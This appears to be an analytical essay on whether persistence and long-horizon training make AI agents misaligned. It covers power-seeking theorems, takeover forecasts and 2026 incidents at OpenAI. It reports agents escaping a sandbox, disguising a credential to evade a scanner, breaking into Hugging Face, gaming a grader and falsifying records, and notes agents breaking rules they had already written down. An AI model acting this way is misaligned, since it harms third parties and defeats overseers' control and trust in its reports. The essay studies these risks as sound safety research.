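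The best-known recent warning came from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that people trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the risk over three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he and Geoffrey Hinton explained the risk by saying that training gives models an incentive to get high scores, which is different from teaching them to help people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

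Christiano's forecast depends on much more than persistence. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk of takeover over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and connected it to a roughly one-in-three chance that AI far better than humans at almost everything arrives within that year if nobody slows down. He expects better graders and fixes for reward hacks to help for the next few generations of models, but worries that they will stop being enough after that. Christiano recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he gave the interview as a private citizen. The worked example supports his account of the incentive, but it can't support a probability of takeover, because whether its result is positive or negative depends on detection rates and penalties that companies rarely publish.

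### Less checking of longer work

Checking a long task properly is slow. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each of an agent's 3,000 steps needs 25 hours, so most people would instead read the agent's summary and look at the result.

People also check agents less as they get used to them. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's usage data, in which new users let the company's coding agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. These figures show that checking declines with experience, but not whether it declines as tasks get longer. Experienced users may also have learned which jobs are safe to leave to the agent.

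Lee and colleagues tested whether attention matters by giving agents three tasks that were impossible within the rules. In one, an agent had to shrink a store of records below a size limit, which it could do only by deleting records under a legal hold. Instructions to keep going raised the share of runs with violations from 29.2% to 58.3% across four models. The researchers then added simulated users. Across the three models whose weights are public, an agent whose user said "I trust you" and told it to continue broke a rule in 65.3% of runs, about as often as one working alone. When the user asked whether the agent was confident in what it had just done, and why, without hinting at safety, the rate fell to 41.7%, close to the 38.9% for these models without the instructions to keep going. The evidence is limited to three tasks and scripted users, and the persistence came from prompts instead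 of training, but the result suggests that a person's presence does little if the person asks nothing.

Even a careful reviewer can miss a problem when approving steps one at a time. Suppose a company asks an agent to reduce its storage bill. The agent lists the backups, marks the older ones as unused, shortens the retention period from 90 days to one and lets the nightly clean-up run. Each step is routine, but together they delete almost all of the company's backups. An agent can also split up an action on purpose to avoid detection. One of OpenAI's models split a credential into two fragments so that a scanner would not recognise it. Hochberg points out that several agents could also divide a harmful plan between them, so that a monitor checking each agent separately would find nothing wrong.

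This part of the argument applies mainly to step-by-step approval and to people with little time. Another model can read all 3,000 steps and judge where they are leading, and OpenAI has adopted this kind of monitoring. Long-horizon work then depends on the quality of the automated monitor, which also determines whether training rewards hidden shortcuts.

### Can persistence make agents safer?

Sceptics can say that persistence also helps with safety. A persistent agent rereads its instructions, tests its own work and keeps looking for a permitted solution when a less persistent one would have given up. Two findings support this. OpenAI found that better memory for instructions kept its model aligned for longer. In another test, Lee and colleagues told agents working alone to keep notes on what they were doing and the basis for each decision. Violations fell from 51.4% to 35.4%, though one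 model didn't improve.

But knowing a rule often doesn't stop an agent from breaking it. In the office tasks of *Unfinished-Bench*, when persistent agents broke a rule in an internal document, the rule had already appeared on the agent's screen before it first used a work tool in 98.3% of cases. In 89% of a sample of these violations, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. The agents usually justified the violation by citing the user's goal. They were following instructions persistently, but they put the user's request above a rule that the user had no authority to lift. Persistent agents broke the same rule in only 8.5% of runs when the user stated it in the request, compared with 43.6% when it was in an internal document.

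Another reply puts the responsibility on people. In *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the education company DeepLearning.AI points out that people had taught the models to look for security flaws, set them to work on a hacking test and switched off some of the protections that could have stopped them. On this view, the remedy is to keep the safeguards on. That would reduce the opportunity for harm, but this view doesn't explain why the agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. The same article offers the explanation that training on task completion can teach a model to treat any obstacle, including a safeguard, as something to get past, which is close to the third premise.

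## Whether training on long tasks gives models long-term goals

An agent may break into a server only to pass its current test. A stronger claim about long-horizon training is that it will give models goals that outlast their tasks. This claim has two parts. The first is that a model that learns to steer towards distant results will develop lasting goals. The second is that almost any lasting goal gives a model reason to gain access, collect resources, avoid shutdown and resist any correction that would interfere with the goal. Researchers worked on the second part long before anyone trained language models to work for days.

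### Why many goals favour power

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro conjectured that very capable goal-directed AI systems would tend to seek power because it helps with nearly any goal. For example, a system built to prove theorems and one built to sell shoes would both do better with more computing power, and neither could achieve anything after being switched off. Goals pursued because they help achieve other goals are called instrumental goals. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some instrumental goals raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

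Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an AI system won't necessarily seek power just because power would help it reach its goals. Money would help most people reach their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they were sure to get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. An AI system with several goals could likewise find power useful without seeking it. A catastrophe would also require many systems to pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

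Bostrom's thesis also doesn't explain why a language model would have a final goal at all. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute offers an explanation in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He defines wanting by behaviour, so an AI wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. A chess program that wins however its opponent plays wants checkmate in this sense, whatever happens inside it. Long real-world tasks are full of surprises, and an agent that changed its goal after each surprise would rarely finish. Soares therefore considers it almost a tautology that an AI that gets good at long tasks will want things.

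He adds, with less argument, that a model's goal may not be the one its developers trained it for. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans ended up wanting good meals and friends who admired them, and they invented birth control. A developer who discovered such a mismatch late would face a system that is excellent at getting around obstacles, and an attempt to shut it down would be an obstacle to its goal.

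Soares's definition of wanting makes his first point hard to deny but also weaker than it sounds, because it doesn't require a want to outlast the instruction behind it. An agent that spends a week repairing payroll software wants working payroll in his sense, but the next week it could want something quite different for another customer. A later review of the essay adds that an AI could also want to act with integrity, and that this could outweigh its wish to finish a task, as it does in many people.

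The same review notes that developers could choose not to build AI that pursues long-term goals on its own. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in Science, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. They argue that long-term planning agents in general, not only those trained by reinforcement learning, have an incentive to deceive people and thwart their control. They don't expect testing to reveal this danger in sufficiently capable agents, because an agent that plans far enough ahead and can recognise a test has a reason to behave well until the test is over. The case for such a drastic rule depends on how general the incentive is.

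### What the power-seeking theorem proves

The best-known attempt to settle that mathematically is *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019). They model the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for being in each state. A policy is optimal if no other policy collects more reward. They define the power of a state s as how well an agent starting there could do on average across many possible goals:

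$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here R is a reward function that represents a goal, and V* is the most reward the agent can collect from s under that goal. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward once for every step of delay. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't affect that reward, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can choose between two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

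A small example shows why an optimal agent would avoid shutdown under most reward assignments. Suppose an agent must end up permanently in one of three states: switched off, in room A or in room B. It maximizes its long-run average reward, so it goes to the state with the highest reward. The rewards 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to these states in six ways. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them, so the agent avoids shutdown in the other four. With 1,000 rooms instead of two, it would choose shutdown in only one of every 1,001 assignments.

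Turner and colleagues prove a general version for an agent that maximises average reward and can't leave the shutdown state. For any reward function, they consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. At least as many of these reassignments favour ending up elsewhere as favour shutdown. When there are two or more alternatives to shutdown, the number favouring them can be strictly larger. By the same reasoning, most reward functions make it optimal for Pac-Man to avoid the ghosts, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

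The proof covers perfectly optimal agents that see the whole state of a finite world, and no language model is like that. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that "most" gives every reassignment of rewards equal weight, whereas developers choose rewards deliberately. They also don't prove that optimal agents would take over. They only conjecture that such agents would gather resources at others' expense, and they say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers anyone else.

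Thorstad's best objection is to the counting of states. He replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large set of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in which it does nothing but count sheep. If the three-place example had ten such states, 10 of its 12 final places would be harmless, so the best reward would fall on a harmless one in 10 assignments out of 12. If such counts predict behaviour, developers can make AI safe by adding more harmless states. If a sensible agent would treat all ten as much the same, counting states was never a good guide to whether it would accept shutdown. The objection leaves the theorem intact but mostly undermines its use for predicting behaviour.

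Later proofs relax some of the assumptions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) does not assume that the agent is optimal. It requires only that changing a setting, such as the reward, can redirect the agent towards many different outcomes. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers the many goals that fit the rewards an agent saw in training, and proves that an agent with one of those goals will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. But *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that this proof roughly assumes that the agent is equally likely to learn each of the fitting goals, and that the agent discounts the future very little. The first assumption brings back the counting problem.

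Instrumental convergence could still be true. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends the core of the idea but finds it more predictive for agents with a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. For current systems, *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that researchers have demonstrated power-seeking only in proofs and small simulated grids, and that they don't yet know whether the leading models internally assign a negative value to shutdown.

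### How far ahead a goal has to reach

How much an agent cares about the future can decide whether shutdown is worth avoiding. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now, after which its operator switches it off, or it can stay on and receive 0.1 at every step from the next one onwards. Staying on is worth

$$0.1(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots) = \frac{0.1\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

At a discount factor of 0.9, this comes to 0.9, so the agent takes the reward of 1 and accepts shutdown. At 0.99, it comes to 9.9, so the agent stays on. The agent's choice changes at a discount factor of about 0.91. Its reward function is the same in both cases, and only how much it discounts later rewards differs.

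A deadline has a similar effect. If the agent doesn't discount rewards but counts only those before a fixed deadline, staying on is worth 0.1 for each remaining step. Resisting shutdown is then worthwhile only if more than ten steps remain, and after the deadline the agent gains nothing by resisting.

Training with a low discount factor would not necessarily prevent long-term goals, because the discount factor is only a setting of the training algorithm. When training ends, only the model's weights remain, and they may encode a goal with a different time span, or no goal at all. Turner later argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward reinforces whatever computations led to it and does not, in general, become what the model pursues.

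A model's goals can extend less far or further into the future than the discount factor used in its training would suggest. DeepSeek's training formula, described earlier, gives every step in an attempt the same credit, which amounts to a discount factor of 1. Yet a model trained this way on five-minute algebra problems need not develop goals that extend beyond the current problem. Conversely, a model trained with heavy discounting to run a simulated shop might learn to make the shop grow, an aim that earns reward at every step and has no end date. Developers can also teach long-term planning in very short episodes, for example by having a model write a ten-year business plan in ten minutes and scoring it immediately.

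### The objection from short training runs

Rohin Shah, who heads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, doubts that training will produce the goals needed for a takeover. In a June 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he agreed that developers could easily and accidentally train models to be deceptive. But he said they won't run reinforcement learning over year-long trajectories, and put the limit at "a week or a month at most". He argued that the natural prediction is a model that takes every chance to get a high score by the end of the week, whereas taking over the world would serve only a much longer-term goal.

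Shah, who was giving his own opinion and not Google's, finds long-term misaligned goals plausible enough to spend his career on preventing them, but he has seen no convincing argument that they arise by default. He doesn't base this view on how well today's models behave, because his original worry was about overseeing systems whose reasoning people can't follow, and he thinks such systems don't exist yet.

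One reply is that goals may generalise past the training episode, and Shah grants that no argument rules this out. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys in a simple game. In a setting with many keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. A model trained for a week at a time to keep a service running could similarly learn an aim that extends beyond the week. Thorstad doubts that such mistakes will grow with capability, because any modern language model can explain why hoarding keys is silly. That is weak reassurance, since the agents in the office tests described earlier often wrote down a rule and then broke it. Still, week-long training could instead produce a habit of finishing the job and stopping, which would earn the same reward.

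The limit on training length could also disappear. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) considers agents that keep learning after their release. Such an agent would learn from whatever its job rewards, on tasks that may last for weeks, and its developer would no longer choose the training data. The agent might think about conflicts between its goals and store its conclusions, whereas today's models without memory lose theirs when a session ends. If many copies shared a memory, one copy's conclusions could spread to the rest. These are predictions about possible designs. The risk would be much smaller if the agents stored what they learned as readable text that people or monitors could check.

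The other reply is that Shah's prediction isn't comforting even if it is correct. An agent that takes one step a minute takes 10,080 steps in a week. By the earlier calculation, it would gain from avoiding shutdown on Monday even if it cared about nothing after Sunday. Next week's agent would have the same incentive. Short-term reward seeking can therefore repeatedly produce hidden violations and resistance to oversight. But it doesn't give the agent a motive to behave well for years while waiting for a chance to seize power, or to save up access for later. Shah's objection is therefore a strong reason to doubt that kind of patient scheme, but only a weak reason to doubt the risk of the out-of-bounds actions that outcome rewards encourage.

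### Coherent goals or a hot mess

If training gives a model a lasting wrong goal, its failures should tend in one direction. If the model merely loses its way, they should scatter. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured which of these happens as models reason for longer. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, on science and general-knowledge questions, 500 software repairs, and questions about matters such as self-preservation. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question and split the error into two parts:

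$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}, \qquad \text{Incoherence} = \frac{\text{Variance}}{\text{Error}}$$

Bias is how far the model's average behaviour is from the right answer, and variance is how much its attempts differ from one another. In the software repairs, suppose a model's code passes a certain test in a fraction p of its runs. The error is then 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so the incoherence (variance divided by error) is p. A model that fails all 30 runs has an incoherence of zero, and one that fails three of them has an incoherence of 90%.

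Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned longer or took more actions, across all the tasks and leading models in the study. Because harder questions take longer, Hägele and colleagues also split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer answers were clearly more incoherent, but about as accurate. Giving models a larger reasoning budget reduced incoherence slightly in most cases. Averaging several answers reduced it more, since variance fell in proportion to the number averaged, but averaging can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

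Model size had no consistent effect on how coherent the errors were. Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy questions and somewhat less coherent ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a step-by-step procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so the models learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

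Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics quickly objected to the word "incoherence". In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, published in February 2026, RobertM points out that the paper's measure rates a nearly perfect model as highly incoherent if its rare errors are random, and rates a rock as perfectly coherent. He also argues that in most of the experiments larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. One of the researchers conceded that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, and the paper now calls its measure "error-incoherence". *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

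The software formula supports the critics' main point. A model that always fails a test because the bug is too hard for it gets the same score as one that always fails on purpose. So bias on these tasks mostly can't distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill. A model that hid a wrong goal by answering correctly would show no error. The effect of length may also have an innocent explanation. A long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can, so the pattern may come partly from the questions.

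Two other papers report how agents behave during long runs, but neither tests how training on long runs affects their goals. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes tests in which models ran a simulated vending-machine business, with runs of more than 20 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a "meltdown" loop from which it rarely recovered. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) followed trading agents through a simulated year. The odds that a message was misaligned fell by about 10% every 30 days, although earlier research had suggested that such messages would become more common. The loss of bankrupt agents can't fully explain this, because the odds also fell within individual agents.

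The Hot Mess study gives sceptics of long-term goals some support, because it found that longer reasoning did not by itself make models fail in a more consistent direction. Proponents can reply that the study tested models available in the summer of 2025 and limited each software repair to one hour, and that companies have since worked hard to make models more consistent over days. Training on long tasks directly rewards that consistency, because an agent that drifts from its task rarely finishes it. The study also provides little evidence about what happens when the training target itself is wrong. Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks had no serious problem of this kind, but they worry that where one exists, it would come to dominate the errors of more capable models. They therefore recommend relatively more work on reward hacking.

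A more direct test would train two copies of a model on similar work, one in short episodes and one in long ones, until they were equally skilled. Researchers would then give both copies chances to gain access that could be useful only after the current task ended. If the copy trained on long episodes took those chances more often, that would be evidence of lasting goals, because persistence within the task could not explain the difference.

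## What OpenAI's long-running models did in 2026

Two cases at OpenAI in 2026 show how persistent models behaved when nobody was trying to provoke them. In the first, a model got round a restriction to publish a result that OpenAI had told it to keep internal. In the second, hundreds of agents attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI says persistence was one cause of both. But neither case was an experiment, and other factors could explain much of the behaviour.

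### An hour spent publishing a result

In the first case, OpenAI tested the model that disproved Erdős's conjecture on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found an improvement. OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model instead followed the contest's own instructions, which were to submit entries on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The sandbox was supposed to block outside access, but OpenAI reports that the model took an hour to find a weakness and then posted its entry, whereas earlier models had given up on that step.

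OpenAI quickly closed the entry but couldn't undo the harm, which was small, because other contestants had already seen the entry. Six later record-setting entries cite it.

The conflicting instructions probably explain why the model tried to publish. Forgetting may have contributed, since OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs. Persistence explains why the model treated a blocked connection as a problem to solve, which the other two causes don't. But greater skill could also account for part of the difference from earlier models, because a weaker model might have searched for a workaround for an hour and found none.

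As described earlier, the same model also disguised a credential to get it past a scanner while trying to retrieve other systems' private solutions to its task. It openly told the user that it was getting round the scanner, so anyone reading along could have caught it. After pausing access and adding its whole-trajectory monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One of the misses was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, which did no damage only because it timed out.

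OpenAI published this account on July 20 and said it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access. On the same day, its staff linked a different group of its agents to a break-in at Hugging Face.

### From a missing file to a break-in

The model that drove the break-in was a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. OpenAI trained it for persistence and for working with other agents, among other things, and called it the "highly-persistent internal model".

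The trouble began on May 8, when an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet from online files. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because the agent's sandbox had no internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agent kept looking for a solution and tried to reach the internet through an internal server that supplied software to agents. The attempt failed but left a file on the server. Four days later, an agent in another training run left a note there asking for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and began to reply, although they were supposed to work separately. By late May, agents had reached the internet through the server.

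OpenAI missed several chances to intervene. One of its teams noticed the notes and the internet access in late May. On June 27, staff traced an alert to agents in a hacking test and advised that the test could continue. The agents' activity crashed the server on July 4, and OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the notes. Hacking tests resumed on July 7, and agents had a new message board running the next day.

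The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each give the agent a program with a known flaw. The agent must use the flaw to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), done with the nonprofit Redwood Research, reports that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the new board by July 13, posting over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attacking agents ran on the persistent model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

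The agents found credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online, then exploited unknown flaws to get further in. They ran commands on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing which model was behind it.

Most of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) but 93% of those discussed, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Even some of the "solved" tasks may have been impossible to solve as intended. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, but OpenAI's grader accepted a correct flag however the agent had obtained it.

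Participation also rose with reasoning effort. OpenAI had given some agents far larger reasoning budgets than its customers can use.

### What training had rewarded

OpenAI found precedents when it reviewed the model's training. One agent had to recreate a software library without access to the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and earned a high score. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent took full control of its machine, changed the time and was rewarded.

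In one of the training runs that contributed to the persistent model, this kind of probing became more common as training went on. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as frequent overall, but serious ones, such as those that shared data, rose sharply. Hochberg points out that OpenAI has reported that when its misalignment monitors flag an attempt, it keeps the attempt in training and leaves the reward unchanged. This may stop models from learning to hide from the monitors, but it also means detection alone doesn't discourage the behaviour.

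These findings are direct evidence that outcome rewards can reinforce out-of-bounds methods in a leading company's own training. They don't show how much of the increase the rewards caused, because the model was also becoming more skilled, and a more skilled model finds more weaknesses to exploit. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) nevertheless suspects that training is the main explanation for the case, noting that the first events happened while OpenAI was training a model rather than testing a finished one.

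### Looking for answers or studying the scorer

OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as trying to find solutions online. Hugging Face's investigation, as summarised in *Deviant Machines* (2026), likewise concluded that the agents had apparently guessed the solutions were stored there. METR and Redwood found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They held back from submitting it because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have had a perfect score almost immediately, but they spent days looking for ways to fool the check they expected.

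METR's team had AI models classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour for joining. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
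| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive in about 60% of cases and solutions in about 30%. The team had no time to check these labels carefully and says the two motives were often hard to tell apart. OpenAI's blog post on the incident also says most agents already had the correct flag and were trying to satisfy the grader, so the two accounts differ mostly in emphasis.

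Still, the difference helps explain why the attack lasted so long. An agent whose only goal is to find an answer can stop when it has one, but these agents had the answer and assumed it wouldn't earn the score, and they saw nothing that contradicted this. The table also shows that most of them sought access and credentials for general use, which are instrumental goals, though the final goal in most cases was to pass a test.

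Some behaviour is harder to explain if the model was pursuing only its own score. Agents recruited volunteers for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteers' own tasks but might reveal something useful to the other agents. One agent that still had a very large budget hesitated, then agreed after others pressed it. This could be a sign of goals beyond an agent's own task, but a habit of teamwork is a simpler explanation. OpenAI had trained the model to collaborate, and many volunteers thought their own chances of success were already gone.

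### Refusals and concealment

Some agents refused to take part. One saw what others were doing to Hugging Face and wrote in its reasoning, "clearly unethical. We won't." Another vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the agent that proposed it complied.

But METR found that such concerns rarely changed what agents did. Of 533 agents that were active on the board before and during the attack, over 90% quickly joined it. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the scope of its task but continued, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation.

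A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person. None did so.

The agents put much more work into concealment. They developed ways to falsify the records of their actions, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain false entries. The entries that METR found were small, obvious tests. The agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer and only rarely reasoned about hiding from people. This makes a long-term plot against OpenAI unlikely, but it is only partly reassuring, because people would have had to rely on the same records.

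### What the investigators could see

Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in July and August. They had the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the persistent model, which OpenAI had locked away.

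OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except the general scope and terms of the work. It let METR quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning. METR says nothing OpenAI removed was important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. One of the noted removals concerns how OpenAI trained and used the persistent model, which is the information outsiders would most need to judge whether persistence training caused the behaviour. How the behaviour arose in training was also outside the agreed scope, so the evidence on it comes only from OpenAI.

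The investigators examined almost nothing from before July 7 or after July 13. Because the transcripts were so long, they relied for most of the reading on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes and often adopted the perspective of the agents it was reading about, and the investigators can't rule out that it misled them. They also say that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some decisions about the text, but they stand by their findings.

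### How much can persistence explain?

OpenAI attributes the models' behavior to impossible tasks, persistence over long runs, and messages from other agents. The published data aren't enough to separate the effect of persistence from that of the other two, so they don't show that persistence in particular is to blame.

Participation rose with reasoning effort, but OpenAI doesn't report assigning effort and difficulty at random, so task difficulty may explain the rise. For example, if 10% of agents with hard tasks and 1% of those with easy tasks end up on the board regardless of effort, and 80% of high-effort runs but only 20% of low-effort runs involve hard tasks, participation will be 8.2% in the high-effort group and 2.8% in the low-effort group. Agents that ran longer also had more time to find the board, which was busier later on. In any case, effort measures how long an agent can work,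 not how persistent it is.

The persistent model's 95% share of the attackers also doesn't show that its agents were more likely to join, because neither report says how many agents OpenAI launched on each model. If 95% of all the agents ran on the persistent model, agents on both models were equally likely to join. METR often caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating in its June evaluation, so that model isn't reliably restrained either.

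The number of attackers also exaggerates how much evidence there is, because the agents influenced one another. If the decisions of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, then n agents provide about as much information about the underlying rate as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 533 agents and a correlation of only 0.1, that is about 10. The real correlation is unknown, but participation jumped from about 20% to over 90% after one agent confirmed a way into Hugging Face's systems. That looks more like one event spreading through a crowd than like hundreds of separate decisions.

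OpenAI trained the model to collaborate as well as to persist, and some of that training took place while the earlier message board was in use. Its agents may have turned to the server in July because they had learned that specific behavior in training, and an equally persistent model with a different training history might never have done so.

Models that OpenAI didn't train can behave similarly. For *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026) built simplified versions of four steps in the incident and ran publicly available models on them, 64 times per step. When the open model GLM 5.2 was given a spreadsheet task with missing files, it tried to misuse the internal server in all 64 runs. It expressed reservations about hacking in only two runs, but in 47 it expressed concern that making up the data would be wrong. Requests to other agents for help were rare, but became much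 more common when the researchers added a line to the instructions saying that the model had been trained to collaborate.

So this kind of behaviour doesn't require OpenAI's persistent model. The experiment doesn't rule out persistence as a cause, though, because today's public models have probably had long-horizon training too, and because all the tasks were impossible, with no solvable ones for comparison. Slocum and colleagues also simulated the other agents and wrote some of those agents' notes, and they think this is where their version most likely differs from the real incident.

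Safeguards also made a large difference. In preliminary tests, OpenAI's production software and instructions produced a 100-fold drop in how often a model compromised systems outside its ExploitGym task. Persistence alone is therefore not enough to produce this behaviour. But OpenAI gives only the ratio, not the underlying rates. If the original rate was 50%, a 100-fold drop would leave 0.5%, or 100 agents out of 20,000, and a single agent's message had been enough to start the main board.

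OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But it improved them with hindsight, so they might do worse on a different kind of incident.

### A comparison that would isolate persistence

In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) test suspected causes by rebuilding reported incidents alongside controls that differ only in the suspected cause. In one well-known incident, a coding agent deleted a company's live database. The reported cause was that development work shared that database. In the rebuilt version, current models wiped the data in about half of the runs. When the tests used a temporary database instead, the data survived all 15 runs. Across 108 rebuilt incidents and variants, five models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% in the controls.

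In the Hugging Face case, the suspected cause is the model's training, so the control would have to be another model. OpenAI could make two copies of a partly trained model, then train one to carry on when stuck and the other to stop or ask, by rewarding each for doing so. It would have to give both the same collaboration training and check that they were equally good at hacking. It would then test both in a sealed copy of the network, on the same random mix of solvable and impossible tasks, with the same budgets and safeguards.

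At first each agent should work alone, so that its choices are independent of the others'. About 2,300 agents per copy would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 1% and a 2% rate of out-of-bounds actions, at the usual 5% significance level. OpenAI launched far more agents than that in July. A second round could add message boards, but it would have to compare whole groups of agents, because agents in a group influence one another.

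Suppose the persistent copy went out of bounds in 10% of runs on impossible tasks and the other copy in 4%, while both did so in 1% of runs on solvable tasks. Persistence would then be dangerous mainly when an agent has no legitimate way to succeed, and finding broken tasks would remove most of the added risk. If the gap were just as wide on solvable tasks, repairing the broken ones would not be enough.

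### Cotra and the sceptics

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's two investigators, had expected to find a few agents stealing answers. Writing afterwards in a personal capacity, she said the incident felt more than halfway from the reward hacks known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thinks another jump of the same kind in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company, and she expected agents to be capable of this within about six months. Such a group could recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring, then gain control as the company handed over more of its work.

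One detail in OpenAI's technical report makes part of this story more plausible. On July 19, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the internal server, although no one had planned for one group's gains to pass to the other.

But nobody has defined the scale that "halfway" refers to, and the remaining half contains the hardest steps. The agents would need an aim that outlasts their tests and would have to hide it from people looking for it. Cotra concedes that these agents weren't trying hard to be secretive, though she thinks they easily could have been.

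Sceptics mainly see a badly run test. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* blames the missing safeguards and tasks that had no answer and no way to quit, and calls the models more "off leash" than rogue. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calls the incident more a systems problem than an alignment problem and objects to describing the agents as if they were people. The computer scientist Cal Newport cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had been using increasingly aggressive training methods and had received warnings that they could lead to a hacking incident.

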